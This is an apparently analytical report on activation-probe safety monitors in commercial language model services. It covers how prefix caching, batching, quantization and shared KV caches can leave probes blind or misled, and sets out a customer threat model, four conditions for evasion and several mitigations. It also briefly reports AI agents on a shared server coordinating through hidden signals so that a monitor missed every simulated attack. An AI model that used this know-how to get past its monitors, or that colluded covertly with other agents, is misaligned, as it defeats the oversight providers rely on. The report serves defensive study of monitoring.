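# Serving infrastructure as a way past activation monitors in language models

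## How an activation monitor works inside a language model service

An activation monitor is a safeguard that uses a language model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of its text. While processing a request, the model computes a long list of these numbers for every fragment of text at every layer of the network. A small classifier, the activation probe, takes some of those lists as input and returns a score, such as the likelihood that the user wants help with a cyberattack. Companies that sell access to language models use probes to catch misuse, alongside text filters that examine only the prompt or the answer.

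The same companies run their models on serving software designed for speed and low cost. This software reuses work from earlier requests, computes many customers' requests together, and often stores numbers in fewer bits than the developers used in training. Any of these practices can change the numbers that a probe reads, and with reuse the model may not compute some of them at all. Whether an outside customer could exploit the serving software to get past the monitor depends on what happens to a request between its arrival and the reply.

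### From text to hidden states

When a customer pastes a long contract into a chat service and asks for a summary, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each integer into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state, and a probe reads these activations.

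Within a layer, attention carries information from one token to another. The layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights, and uses those weights to add up the values. In a typical chat model, attention works only backwards. The hidden state of the tenth token, for example, depends only on tokens one to ten, which is why a server can safely reuse earlier computations.

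The model handles the contract in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and uses the last token's hidden state to produce the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. Every decode step needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server stores these in graphics processor (GPU) memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them.

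*PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) explains that arithmetic speed limits prefill, which accounts for most of the wait before a long prompt's first output token, while memory speed limits decode. Providers address the first limit with caching across requests and the second with batching.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

When the customer asks a follow-up question about the contract, the new prompt begins with the same tokens as the old one, so its early keys and values would be the same, apart from rounding. A server with prefix caching keeps the KV cache from the first request and reuses it for the shared tokens in the second. It can also reuse the cache between customers whose prompts begin identically, as they do when an application puts the same instructions before every message.

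Servers match prompts in blocks of tokens. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, splits the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each block, and looks for that hash among its stored entries. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM does much the same with 32-token blocks. A server can reuse only whole blocks, so if two prompts share their first 120 tokens and then diverge, a server with 16-token blocks can reuse seven blocks (112 tokens), and a server with 32-token blocks can reuse three (96 tokens). The match also has to run unbroken from the first token, because every later key and value depends on the tokens before it. When memory fills up, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused the longest.

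Shewale and colleagues measured the savings from cache reuse by running a model with 7.6 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100 and sending it prompts with a shared opening of 8,192 tokens. Reuse cut the median time to the first token from 345 milliseconds to 53 in vLLM and from 306 to 58 in TensorRT-LLM. Both programs drew about 92% of the input from the cache. Reuse roughly halved the time when prompts shared 2,048 tokens and made no difference when they had no shared opening. Under heavy traffic, with 32 requests in flight and four different openings of 4,096 tokens, both programs still served 83 to 85% of input tokens from the cache.

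Turning prefix caching off would therefore make a provider's service noticeably less efficient, and few providers seem to do it. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi among the commercial services that use prefix caching. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM both enable it by default in the versions that Shewale and colleagues tested.

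The cache holds keys and values, but a monitor's probe normally reads hidden states. When the server loads a block from the cache, it skips the model's pass over those tokens, so that request produces no new hidden states for them.

### Sharing the processor and saving bits

Services batch requests because reading memory limits the speed of decode. To produce one token, the processor has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. For the model in *PrefixBench-H100*, that is about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the H100 reads about 3.9 terabytes a second. Each step therefore takes at least about 4 milliseconds, so a customer alone on the machine could get at most about 250 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. But the processor can use the same read to advance many requests by one token each. After every token, the serving program removes finished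 requests from the batch and adds waiting ones. A single answer may share the batch with dozens of other requests while it is being generated, and the customer does not choose them.

The other requests in a batch can affect a request's computed numbers only because computers round. With rounded numbers, the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and serving software may split a long sum differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 32. A system has batch invariance if a request's computed numbers do not depend on which other requests share its batch. Fast serving software does not have this property automatically.

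The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. BF16, a common format, stores each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Between 4 and 8 it can represent only multiples of 1/32, so 4.01 becomes 4. Quantization stores or computes numbers with even fewer bits, often eight or four. Typically, a group of numbers shares one scale factor, and the software rounds each number to the nearest of a small set of levels, such as 16 levels with four bits. At eight bits per parameter, the 15-gigabyte model shrinks to under 8 gigabytes, which leaves more memory for cached prompts and less data to read at each step. A provider can quantize the parameters, the activations, the KV cache or any combination of these.

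This can matter to a probe because its developers may well not train it under exactly the conditions in which it later runs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that a team may collect training activations at one batch size and precision and deploy the probe at another.

### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. With xⱼ for the hidden state of token j, w for the weights and b for a constant, the token's score is

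sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

If a hidden state had only three entries, (1, 2, −1), and the weights were (0.5, 1, −1.5) with b at zero, the score would be 0.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 4. The sigmoid function then maps the score to a probability, which turns 0 into 50% and 4 into about 98%. Developers run the language model on examples labeled harmful or harmless and adjust the weights and b until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model itself.

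Developers differ on which layers a monitor reads and when it reads them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by cross-validation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also used one layer from the middle of the model. They studied only prompts, so their probes read activations from prefill. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic probe that reads the activations of all layers, concatenated into one vector, and returns a new score at every token as the model generates its answer.

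### From token scores to one verdict

A thousand-token prompt produces a thousand probe scores, which the service must combine into one decision. The rule for combining them matters as much as the probe's weights.

One option is to keep only the score of the last token, on the theory that attention has by then gathered up whatever was relevant earlier. McKenzie and colleagues tried this and found that it did consistently poorly. The mean is the next simplest rule:

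(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Kramár and colleagues use the mean as their baseline and compare it with several alternatives. An exponential moving average runs through the tokens in order and blends each new score with the average so far:

m₀ = 0, and mⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old scores fade. The researchers set it to 0.5 and take the highest value the average reaches in the text. A plain maximum uses the highest token score without averaging.

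Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens deserve notice. It borrows the model's own mechanism on a small scale. A small neural network first transforms each hidden state into a vector yⱼ. The probe has a learned query vector q, which determines how much weight a token gets, and a learned value vector v, which determines its score:

Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · yₖ)

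The weights aⱼ add up to 1. A probe may have several such pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up their results. Kramár and colleagues also built MultiMax, a version that replaces the weighted average in each head with a maximum.

A five-token prompt is enough to show how far these rules diverge. If only the middle token looked alarming, the scores might be 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0.

| Rule | Working | Result |
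|---|---|---|
| Last token | the fifth score | 0 |
| Mean | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.8 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | running values 0, 0, 2, 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| Attention, if weights grow as the exponential of the score | 0.93 × 4 | 3.7 |
| Maximum | the third score | 4 |

The attention figure of 3.7 is based on the assumption that the probe has learned to give most weight to the tokens it scores highest. If the query vector gave every token the same weight, the result would be the mean, 0.8.

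If the same alarming word appears in a 500-token prompt, the mean drops to 0.008, while the highest moving average stays at 2 and the maximum at 4. The moving average also rises when high scores persist. Four scores of 4 in a row take it to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, whereas the maximum reaches 4 after the first score and is therefore the same for one high-scoring token as for a whole paragraph of them.

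Averaging scores over a whole prompt and relying on the maximum both have drawbacks. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe with mean scoring missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, while a MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% but raised false alarms on 7.8% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, they took attention-weighted averages over short sliding windows and then the maximum over the windows, which missed 3% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless prompts. The choice of method also depends on what counts as harm. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where the evidence tends to lie in the conversation as a whole, and found that the mean performed well compared with attention weighting.

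A further difficulty is that a probe running during generation has to score each token, while its developers label whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues describe two exchanges that open with the same harmless passage, after which one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless. In training, they averaged scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single spike has little effect. They also weighted the training error towards the positions with the highest harm scores, so that a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the error. In live use they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number between tokens instead of 16. The service can stop an answer as soon as this average crosses the limit, so its highest value effectively determines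 whether the answer is stopped.

The limit, or threshold, is a business decision as much as a technical one. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate question that resembles an attack. Harmful requests are rare, and operators would soon drop a monitor that often interrupted ordinary customers. The monitor reaches a verdict by comparing a continuous score with the fixed threshold, so a small disturbance in the activations can flip the verdict only if the score was already close to the threshold.

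### Why providers use probes

Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model has already computed the activations to answer the customer by the time a probe runs, so the monitor only has to do one more multiplication. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed reusing the model's computation in this way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the model's size with almost no extra computation.

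*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. By the same estimate, a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second model as capable as the first to check everything could double the cost of the service.

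Probes take little compute, but they miss many high-stakes conversations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. They concluded that neither should act alone when a false alarm would affect a user. A probe makes more sense as a first filter. In the usual arrangement, called a cascade, the probe screens everything and a classifier that needs more compute examines what it flags. Probes also tend to err on different exchanges from text classifiers, which is a reason to combine the two even when budget is not a constraint.

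### Who runs them

Anthropic has been the most explicit about its use of probes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a two-stage defence against harmful cyber use. A probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model's verdict, combined with the probe's, determines whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, and again credited strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards with making general release possible.

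The design comes from the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it classified traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. It used 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

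In Google's shorter public statement, Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". Their experiments concerned cyberattack prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the statement doesn't establish how closely the probes in production resemble the ones in the paper. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2025 description of its biology safeguards in which the first tier is "a fast, topical classifier model". Such a classifier could work on text alone, so the description doesn't establish that OpenAI uses activation probes.

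Some monitors draw on a model's internal state without using a probe. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude writes a compact safety assessment of the conversation so far. Prefix caching reuses the conversation already in the KV cache, so the assessment adds only a few tokens of input and output. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that caching also keeps repeated checks by separate classifiers from requiring too much computation as an answer grows.

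### Who the attacker is

The attacker considered here is an ordinary customer of a hosted service who has one or more accounts and can send any text at any time. They see the answer or refusal and can measure how long it took to arrive. Pennas and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker in their work on cache timing, a regular user of the service's programming interface with no direct access to the cache. Other customers, or tenants, share the same machines and may also be victims.

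An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot read the activations or the probe's score, and does not know the threshold. The provider picks the number format. The customer has some influence over the cache, since two prompts with the same opening may well share stored blocks, but the server controls which blocks are kept and for how long. Some published attacks on language models compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. This requires a copy of the model's parameters, which the customer does not have, so results that depend on gradients cannot be assumed to apply to them without further evidence.

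An insider with administrative access to the servers could alter the cache, replace the probe or switch it off. Access controls and audit logs are the defences against this. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without installing a monitor, so they have nothing to attack. Providers also loosen safeguards for some customers. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters as Fable 5.1 but more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted individuals and organizations. A dishonest applicant would have to get through the vetting rather than exploit the serving software.

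## Three views of how much the serving system matters

Published research supports three views of how much the serving system matters to an activation monitor. The first emphasizes the tokens that a server skips, the second how small the changes from batching and quantization are, and the third the security of the shared cache. These views come from the conclusions of separate projects, some of which build on one another, and no researchers have declared their support for one view over the others.

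### Skipped tokens leave gaps

*ProbeX*, an open-source project that attaches a linear probe to a live server, gives reason to worry about skipped tokens. It works with vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program. When a whole prompt is already in the cache, the server recomputes only the last token, whose hidden state it needs to begin the answer. A probe on the last token still works, but a probe that reads all the tokens gets no new hidden states for the cached ones. In a test where prompts shared their openings, this left such monitors 94% blind.

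The strongest form of this argument does not depend on the probe's quality. Better training data or a lower threshold cannot help a probe read a token for which the server computed no hidden state. The model still attends to the cached keys and values, so it can use the entire prompt while the probe reads only a fraction of it. Developers who test a probe offline, running every prompt from scratch, will not see the problem.

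Relying on the last token closes the gap but may make the probe less accurate. *Before the Last Token*, a study of three models, found that last-token probes caught most of the plainly harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks could contain signs of harm in earlier tokens that a probe could have read. McKenzie and colleagues also got poor results with last-token scoring.

However, the gap comes from how the provider connects the probe to the server, which the provider can change. The provider can make the server recompute cached tokens, though this cut throughput by more than half in the *ProbeX* tests. It can also store the hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a feature that keeps them in the same kind of memory as the KV cache, so that prefix caching still works. The feature is meant to help train small models that speed up generation,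 and it saves only the prompt's hidden states. *Hidden states*, a documentation page for the KV cache manager LMCache, describes a similar store.

A provider with a linear probe could also store only the scores, which takes one number per token instead of several thousand. Attention works only backwards, so a cached token's score does not depend on the text that follows it. Anthropic's self-assessment method avoids the problem differently, by having the model itself attend to the conversation's cached keys and values.

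### Rounding is mostly harmless noise

When a probe does receive a hidden state, the values may differ slightly from those it was trained on. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Alizishaan Khatri tested how much this matters by training 768 probes on three open models under one configuration and running them under others. When the probes were applied to the prompt, fewer than one in a thousand classifications changed.

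Khatri argues that a small disturbance rarely changes a probe's classification, because the two classes it separates usually lie well apart. The model's choice of the next token changes more easily, because two of the many thousands of candidates may be almost tied for most likely. If rounding changes which one ranks first, the model writes a different word and may continue with a different answer. Khatri therefore attributes changes in the probe's result mainly to the fact that the text has changed.

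When an answer's text changes, a change in the probe's verdict may well be correct. The probes in this study were about as accurate on answers that had diverged as on those that hadn't. Verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, so a monitor would gain roughly as many false alarms as it lost detections.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after quantization and after fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a task. By a criterion fixed in advance, quantization never made a probe unusable, while fine-tuning did so in about 14% of cases. Duan suggests that the difference comes from what each procedure has to preserve. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behavior and seems largely to preserve its internal geometry too. Fine-tuning can move the information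 a probe relies on to a different direction in the hidden state, which the probe's frozen weights no longer match. The information is usually still there, and Duan could repair the affected probes without new labeled examples.

On this view, a provider should recheck its monitors after every fine-tuning run and worry much less about which requests share a batch.

Neither study tested an attacker, which weakens this evidence. Both measured how often a probe fails on ordinary examples, but an attacker can choose the input and needs only one failure. Khatri also used mild tasks, classifying movie-review sentiment and spam, with at most 16 requests in a batch. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to the noise because they must keep false alarms very low on harder material. Still, a customer who can't control the batch or see the probe's score would find the noise hard to use deliberately.

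### A shared cache is a security boundary

Security researchers are familiar with caches that serve several customers. Such a cache works correctly only if the key for each entry identifies everything the stored result depends on. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) turned this into rules for language model servers. Two inputs may share a key only if they are equivalent, different tenants must have different keys, and nobody should be able to construct two inputs whose keys collide. They found popular open-source programs that broke these rules, often because the developers had picked hash functions for speed.

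The remedies are just as familiar and include cryptographic hash functions, a secret random value in the key, and keys that describe an image completely. The developers of six programs acknowledged the faults that Wu and colleagues reported, and three programs, including vLLM, had adopted fixes by publication.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, reach the same boundary by considering privacy. A cached prompt gets a faster answer, so customers who share a cache may be able to find out whether somebody else has sent a particular text. Other researchers have tried to hide the difference in speed, but Sun and Xiao prove that any benefit a customer can observe from other people's cached text also reveals information about that text. They define a trust domain as a group whose members need no protection from one another. They call sharing beyond a trust domain "a choice to leak, not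 a timing problem to be engineered away", and recommend a separate cache salt for each domain.

Pennas and colleagues prefer to share prefixes by default and isolate only those whose reuse looks suspicious, which preserves more of the savings. Sun and Xiao dispute that this is enough and report that they could still detect cached text under this scheme.

Much of the remaining work is ordinary debugging. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, point out that a cache shared across servers may identify entries only by their tokens and a rough description of the model, so it can return state that a differently customized model computed. Their fix adds the missing details to the cache key. *KVGuard* (2026) treats cache faults as memory errors and checks for them while the server runs. It covered all 29 cache bugs in the patch histories of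 vLLM and SGLang and found eight new violations.

A fault of this kind affected paying customers in 2026. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. According to KIberblick's German news report *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), 155 answers to extremely long prompts contained text from other customers' requests between 27 August and 9 September. An outside researcher reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty program, and Cloudflare fixed it.

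The security view is attractive because it requires no theory of probes. If every cached block comes from the right text, model and trust domain, the model's answer will match that of a fresh computation, apart from rounding. But sound cache keys don't improve the monitor's coverage, since even a correct cache hit skips computing hidden states.

### How the views fit together

All three views can be true of a single request. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the server loads cached entries for 960 of them. A probe without stored hidden states or scores for those tokens can read only the other 40. The hidden states of those 40 may be nearly the same as in any other batch, as Khatri's results suggest. Monitoring the computation is worthwhile only if the 960 cached entries belong to this text and this version of the model, which is what concerns Wu and colleagues.

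The *ProbeX* tests support two of the views. Besides the coverage gap, they showed that common quantization formats left probes intact and that only a crude four-bit method damaged one of them. Sun and Xiao cite the work of both Wu and Song as related research.

The three views differ mainly on where a provider should focus its effort, and the answer depends on the monitor. Missing hidden states greatly affect a probe that averages over the prompt but barely affect one that reads only newly generated tokens. However, probes on generated text are the most exposed to changes in wording. A provider that fine-tunes a model every month has more reason to heed Duan than one that leaves the parameters unchanged.

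The three concerns overlap. A store of hidden states is a cache, so it needs the same care with keys and isolation. Caching and rounding can also interact. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that quantization amplifies the differences that cached state causes in a model's answers. It also notes that evaluations of caching usually record speed, memory and sometimes average accuracy, without checking whether a request gets the same answer from a full cache as from an empty one.

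### Four conditions for evasion

A blind spot, a flipped verdict and a leaking cache are all weaknesses, but none of them alone amounts to a customer getting past the monitor. A claim of evasion has to meet four conditions:

1. A customer can influence the state of the serving system.
2. That state changes what the monitor reads, enough to change its verdict.
3. The model still gives the harmful answer.
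4. The other safeguards miss it.

Any customer who sends a prompt meets the condition on influence in a weak sense, since the server may cache the prompt. It is now harder for customers to influence state that other customers use. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a late 2024 audit by Gu and colleagues, who detected prompt caching at eight of 17 commercial providers and found that seven of the eight shared the cache across users. Sun and Xiao write that commercial services now limit sharing to an organization, workspace or account, although a reseller may put many people behind one account.

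Some experiments don't test whether an attacker could influence the serving system. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines single-bit memory errors that the researchers injected themselves, and leaves open whether an attacker could cause such an error in practice.

The coverage gap is the clearest published effect of the serving system on what the monitor reads. But a missing hidden state changes the verdict only if the evidence of harm was in that token and the provider had not kept an earlier score for it.

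A serving fault that misleads a probe may not help an attacker, who also needs the model to give a harmful answer. The probe reads the same hidden states that the model uses to write, so a disturbance big enough to mislead the probe may also spoil the answer. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size altered the model's choice of next token about 15 times as often as it altered a probe's verdict. If a faulty cache supplies the wrong text, the model responds to that text. Tokens that the probe skips are an exception, because the model can still use them. Even then, the model may refuse, since its safety training does not depend on the monitor.

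The remaining safeguards vary by provider. A text filter does not use hidden states, so gaps in them do not affect it. The second stage of a cascade gives less protection here than its accuracy suggests, because it never runs on requests that the probe misses.

### The search for a documented case

A search of research papers and press reports up to early December 2026 found no incident or study that meets all four conditions. The search did not cover incident databases or providers' published threat reports, so it may have missed a case.

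In the closest result, EconoTimes' *Shared vLLM Server Let 354 Simulated Attacks Bypass an AI Monitor* (2026) reports that Niranjan Deshpande and David Africa found that AI models on a shared server could coordinate through hidden signals, and that a monitor then missed all 354 simulated attacks. This is a serious finding about the isolation of AI agents, but the work involved no outside customer, and the article doesn't say whether the monitor used activations.

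Wu and colleagues come closer to the customer's position because they showed that cache faults could let content past an automated review. However, they worked on their own servers, and their image reviewer was a model that answered questions about pictures and used no activation probe. The Cloudflare leak happened on a commercial service, but it exposed private text, and neither account of it mentions a monitor.

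The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring. Outsiders who test a closed service without seeing the probe's score would struggle to show that the serving system caused a miss, and a successful attacker would have little reason to publish. Providers can investigate much more easily because they can run the same request with and without cached state and compare the scores.

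## Whether prefix caching hides tokens from the monitor

Serving software normally keeps a layer's hidden states only until the next layer has used them, then reuses the memory. Prefix caching saves only the keys and values, so when a second prompt has the same opening, a probe has no hidden states to read for the tokens in that opening.

*Unified Radix Cache* (2026), from LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, describes how SGLang searches a tree of token sequences before prefill for the longest prefix of the prompt that it has already processed. The tree returns the memory locations of the stored keys and values for that prefix. Prefill covers only the rest of the prompt, so the server has chosen which tokens to skip before any probe runs.

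vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch" because it doesn't change the model's output, and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that use it. But that claim covers only the output, not the activations that a monitor reads.

A monitor also can't simply reconstruct hidden states from the KV cache. A layer computes a token's key and value by multiplying its hidden state by fixed matrices, and in many current models the key and value together contain fewer numbers than the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, while the key and value at one layer have 2,048 in total, so many different hidden states would produce the same pair. LMCache's stated reason for storing hidden states separately is that some programs need them and cannot reconstruct them from the KV cache.

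### 25 rows instead of 57

The developers of vLLM-Omni, a branch of vLLM for models that handle sound and images as well as text, ran into the problem for reasons unrelated to safety. In some of these models, one stage composes a text reply and a second stage turns it into speech, using the first stage's hidden states. If those hidden states are missing for part of the prompt, the second stage doesn't get the input it needs.

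vLLM's *[RFC]: Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)* (2026), a February request for comments, gives a small example. The developers sent two short text prompts to Qwen3 Omni, a model from Alibaba. For the second prompt, the server returned 57 rows of hidden states, one per token, with caching off, and 25 with caching on. The 32 missing rows correspond to two of vLLM's standard 16-token blocks.

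A monitor that read those rows would have covered 25 of the 57 tokens, or 44%. The two questions share only their first two words, so most of the 32 cached tokens were presumably fixed instructions and formatting that the software puts in front of every question. A monitor loses little by skipping text that the operator wrote, so the low coverage may be less of a problem than it seems.

More worryingly, a team could easily overlook the gap. A speech stage with 32 rows missing is likely to fail visibly, but a probe that averages its token scores will still return a normal-looking number when it averages 25 scores instead of 57. A provider can catch this by comparing the number of rows the probe read with the number of tokens in the request.

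### Why the last token is safe

Even when a whole prompt is in the cache, the server recomputes its last token. At every layer, that token attends to all the tokens before it, whether the server has just computed their keys or read them from the cache. The last token's hidden state therefore draws on the whole prompt, just as it would without a cache.

*ProbeX* confirmed this by measurement. The last token's hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.99997 with and without the rest of the prompt coming from the cache, which means the two vectors' directions differed by less than half a degree. Rounding can explain a difference of that size.

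Several published monitors read only the last token of the prompt. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that gives developers access to a model's internal states. One of its sample programs checks AI agents for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the agent. Before the agent acts, a probe on the last token of its prompt estimates the risk that the next action follows such an instruction. The probe can still read this token after a cache hit.

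Relying on the last token lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the material. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, tested small classifiers on 24 ordinary tasks, such as recognizing spam, clickbait and sad tweets. The classifiers averaged 72.8% accuracy with the last token at one layer and 77.1% with the last token at all 42 layers. Adding information from the earlier tokens raised the average by about two percentage points, to 79.3%.

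Jailbreaks are harder to detect from the last token alone. *Before the Last Token* reports that the jailbreaks last-token probes miss do differ from harmless prompts, but mostly along directions in the hidden state that the probe captures poorly. A provider concerned about determined attackers therefore has good reason to probe more than one token.

Some of the newest monitors depend on many tokens by design. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) study streaming probes, which monitor text in real time. They found that existing methods often rely on a few high-scoring tokens and raise false alarms when a sensitive chemical or biological term appears in a harmless context. They instead train the probe for coherence across a segment of text, so its accuracy could suffer more if the server skips part of that segment.

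The model computes every new token during decode, so prefix caching doesn't hide the answer from the monitor as it is generated. In the next turn, the answer is part of the prompt and can come from the cache, but by then a streaming probe has already scored it once.

### Five tokens, three of them cached

The five-token prompt from the first section had scores of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0. If the server takes the first three tokens from the cache, the probe reads only the fourth and fifth, which both score 0. Every scoring rule that depended on the third token then returns 0. Real cache blocks are longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

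The provider can prevent this by saving a few numbers with the cached block. For the mean, it needs the sum of the scores so far and the number of tokens, here 4 and 3. When the next request reuses the block, the probe starts from those values, adds the two new scores, and gets

(4 + 0 + 0) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

which is the result without caching. The moving average needs its current value and its highest value so far, both of which are 2 after the third token. It then falls to 1 and 0.5, and the highest value remains 2.

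Attention weighting requires two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. In the example, each token is weighted by the exponential of its score, so the first three tokens contribute 4 × 54.6 = 218.4 to the numerator and 1 + 1 + 54.6 = 56.6 to the denominator. The two new tokens add nothing to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, so the result is 218.4 / 58.6, which is again 3.7.

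| Rule | No caching | Three tokens cached, nothing saved | Saved with the block | Result with saved numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0 | sum 4, count 3 | 0.8 |
| Highest moving average | 2 | 0 | current 2, highest 2 | 2 |
| Attention | 3.7 | 0 | sums 218.4 and 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0 | highest 4 | 4 |

The saved numbers stay valid for the second request because no token attends to later tokens. A rule that averages scores over a sliding window needs slightly more storage, since the window may include both cached and new tokens. With a 16-token window, the provider would also have to save the last 15 scores.

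In the example, the evidence is lost completely. In a real service, however, the server must have computed every cached token during some earlier request, and a monitor running at the time scored it. The cache hit breaks the link between that score and the current request. If the earlier text was plainly harmful, the service may already have stopped the conversation. The broken link matters more for a monitor that scores the conversation as a whole, because several mildly suspicious passages may justify an alarm only in combination.

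### What *ProbeX* measured

*ProbeX* is the main source of figures on this problem. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B on rented Nvidia A100 and H100 processors.

The project first checked that the probe worked on the live server. On XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the probe had an AUROC of 0.994. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hidden states from the server also matched those from a standard offline program, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Any loss under caching therefore did not come from a faulty reading.

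The test of caching used SGLang and a workload in which prompts shared their openings. Monitors that read the interior of the prompt, meaning the tokens before the last one, received no new hidden states for 94.4% of those tokens. Forcing the server to recompute everything restored coverage but reduced throughput by a factor of about 2.2. The slowdown was small relative to the share of the prompt being recomputed, presumably because generating the answers took much of the time with or without caching.

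The 94.4% depends on the workload as much as on the software, and would have been zero if no two prompts had begun alike. But it is realistic for traffic with a lot of repetition. Shewale and colleagues measured 83 to 92% reuse in tests with long shared openings, and SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact · Inference engine* reports a hit rate above 95% for vLLM in a simulation of AI agents, with 14 simultaneous requests and contexts of up to a million tokens.

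*ProbeX* reports 94.4% as the share of tokens left unread, not the share of attacks a monitor would miss. How many harmful prompts would get through depends on who wrote the cached text. In a customer service application with lengthy standing instructions, the operator wrote most of it. In a long conversation or an agent's work session, it includes the customer's earlier messages and any documents the agent has opened, which are the parts a monitor should check.

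*ProbeX* is also a single engineering project, published as a code repository with its own choice of workload. It didn't test any company's deployed monitor. Anyone can recompute its main numbers from the stored results in a few seconds and repeat the measurements on rented hardware. The vLLM-Omni developers independently ran into the same behavior, that cached tokens produce no hidden states, but the exact percentages come from *ProbeX* alone.

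### Recomputing the prompt

A provider can ensure that the monitor covers every prompt token by making the server process each prompt from the beginning. This needs no new storage, and the monitor works exactly as it did in offline tests. But the provider loses the savings from prefix caching, and customers would wait longer for the first word of each answer.

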